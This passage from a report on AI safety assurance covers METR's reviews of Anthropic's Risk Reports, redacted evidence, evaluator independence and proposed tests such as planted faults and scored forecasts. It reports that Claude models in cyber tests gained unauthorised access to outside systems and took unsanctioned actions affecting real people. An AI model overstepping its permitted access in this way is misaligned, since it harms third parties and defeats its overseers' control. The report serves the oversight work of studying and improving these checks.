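| Continuous monitoring for signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40% |
| Emergency response and review after incidents | Around 40% |
| Red teaming, system-level evaluation and audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Sharing risk information and exercises across borders | Fewer than 30% |
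| Reporting incidents and near misses | Around a quarter |
| Limits on deployment and permissions | About a fifth |

Countries are therefore better at writing rules than at finding out whether the rules work. Only about six of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for reporting incidents, so most have no dependable way to learn that a system that passed its checks has failed.

Qiao and colleagues find that high-income countries are better prepared overall, but the comparison with poorer countries rests on little evidence because only three of the 24 are in the lower-middle- or low-income groups. They also caution against treating the results as a ranking. The tiers, like the scores for companies, describe arrangements that have been made public, and a reporting system can exist on paper without anyone using it. The contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. Two members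 of the SaferAI team also contributed, so the two assessments are not fully independent of each other.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

A company can have a good framework and still reason poorly about the models it has built. Anthropic sets out its reasoning about its own models in its Risk Reports. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the second report is 186 pages long, and Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

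The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, should do little harm.
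5. Anthropic could probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. It is "somewhat likely" that Anthropic could prevent one from hidden misalignment that affects a model everywhere.
7. Anthropic has analysed the threats well enough.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

Anthropic supports the third claim with its experience with earlier models, its work on training processes designed to be adversarial, how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests.

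In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, without the wider access that Anthropic announced for METR that month. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but these did not alter its conclusions.

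The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, as Anthropic had concluded. But their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, not that alignment training or safeguards would have prevented the harm. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

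METR's agreement therefore depends mostly on something close to the first claim, the one that AI progress is most likely to undermine. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibilities that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that capabilities change suddenly as models grow. If a future model can do serious harm covertly, Anthropic will have to rely on its claims about alignment and safeguards, in which Jurkovic and colleagues had much less confidence.

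### True conclusions with weak support

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how people inside the company used the model. In May, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but rejected the evidence for it. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

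On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. In a March review of Anthropic's argument about sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) called several supporting claims weak and relied partly on the fact that the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can reasonably use such later evidence, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model.

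An invented example shows why weak support matters even when the conclusion is true. A company assesses 100 models, of which 90 are safe and ten are dangerous. Its method rates all 90 safe models and eight of the dangerous ones "low risk", so 92 percent of its low ratings are right. Calling every model low risk without assessing any would be right 90 percent of the time, so the method adds almost nothing.

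Later, models become more capable and half of them are dangerous. The same method gives low ratings to 50 safe models and 40 dangerous ones, so only 56 percent of its low ratings are right. The method is no worse than before, but the company can no longer rely on most models being safe. The best question for a reviewer is therefore whether the company would have reached a different conclusion if its model had been dangerous. METR was not confident that Anthropic would have done so in its August argument.

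### Who controls the evidence

Reviewers depend on the developer for much of what they see. Anthropic published its first argument of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with an internal review and a review by METR. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions. A year later, METR had only the internal Risk Report for the October review of misalignment.

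Anthropic has since widened METR's access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic adopts much the same solution as Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors, letting outsiders study confidential material and publish their conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

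Some important evidence stayed private despite the lack of a veto. In November, METR published two documents from a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

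*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what readers could miss in the public version of an Anthropic document. In that version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement may well be true, but readers needed to know how close the estimate was to two because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of progress as a threshold.

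Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

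The objection about authority is stronger. METR can embarrass Anthropic, but it can't stop a release and lacks a bank supervisor's legal powers. The evidence on independence is mixed. METR sharply criticised the August Risk Report when Anthropic could have vetoed the criticism, but outsiders might never learn of a review that a developer did veto, so the published reviews could make reviewers seem freer to speak than they are.

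### What disclosure has brought to light

Supporters of published arguments and repeated reviews can point to mistakes that these have already exposed. One concerned cyber tests in which a misconfiguration gave Claude models internet access they were not supposed to have. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. METR's involvement therefore helped to correct the record before METR had reached any conclusion.

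The same blog post that describes the August Risk Report says that Anthropic retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for dangerous requests. Another commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing alarming facts it could have kept private, including that agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring and that a production training run directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

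A company that discloses this much gives its critics more to work with than one that stays silent, so comparing developers by their number of known mistakes would be unfair. Reviewing several companies at once helps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where METR noted otherwise, none of the additional material the companies redacted was important to its conclusions. Companies can evidently protect some secrets without hiding most of the important evidence.

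In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works with METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that it is premature even to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to first produce and publish much more concrete evidence, so that other scientists can judge whether an evaluator reasoned well and companies find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. METR's November assessment fell short of this standard, through no fault of METR's, because readers got the verdict without most of the best evidence for it.

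### How to test assurance itself

Catastrophes are too rare for the most direct test of assurance, which is to compare reviewers' predictions with what happens. If one reviewer puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent and another at 0.1 percent, the first should expect a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, and the second a 99 percent chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates.

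Incident records are another source of data on how well assurance works. For each incident, investigators could ask which safety claim it contradicted, how long the claim had been false and who found out. For example, the claim that Anthropic's cyber tests had no internet access was false by January 2026 at the latest, when the fourth incident occurred. Anthropic disclosed the first cases in July. A register of such cases would show whether reviews catch false claims sooner over time.

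Outside testers can add cases that the developer does not control. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 35 percent. The rate applies only to that set-up, in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

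**Planted faults** would measure how much reviewers miss. Someone independent could hide 20 known problems in a company's logs without telling the reviewers where they are. If the reviewers find 15 (75 percent) of these and also find six genuine problems, there are probably about eight genuine problems in total, two of which the reviewers missed. This assumes that planted and genuine problems are equally hard to find. A tester could have done the same at the bank by putting a harmless instruction in a payment's reference line. The outside laboratory would have missed the instruction, and the bank would have learned about the weakness before a customer lost money.

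Anthropic's search for incidents included an informal check of this kind. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. The result is reassuring but far from conclusive, because a search that catches only 47 percent of incidents would still have a 5 percent chance of finding all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search.

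**Scored forecasts** would test judgement about events more common than catastrophes. Every Risk Report could give probabilities for events in the next six months, such as an agent reaching an outside system during a test, or a safeguard failing unnoticed for a month. Anyone could later calculate the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

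For example, suppose a developer gives each of five events a 5 percent chance, its reviewer gives each 20 percent, and one of them happens. The developer scores (4 × 0.05² + 0.95²) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.18, and the reviewer scores (4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) ÷ 5 = 0.16. The reviewer's lower score is slightly better, but five events are too few to rule out luck. It would take several years of reports to tell whose judgement deserved more trust. The developer could also improve its score by searching less thoroughly for incidents, so somebody else would have to decide in advance how it must search.
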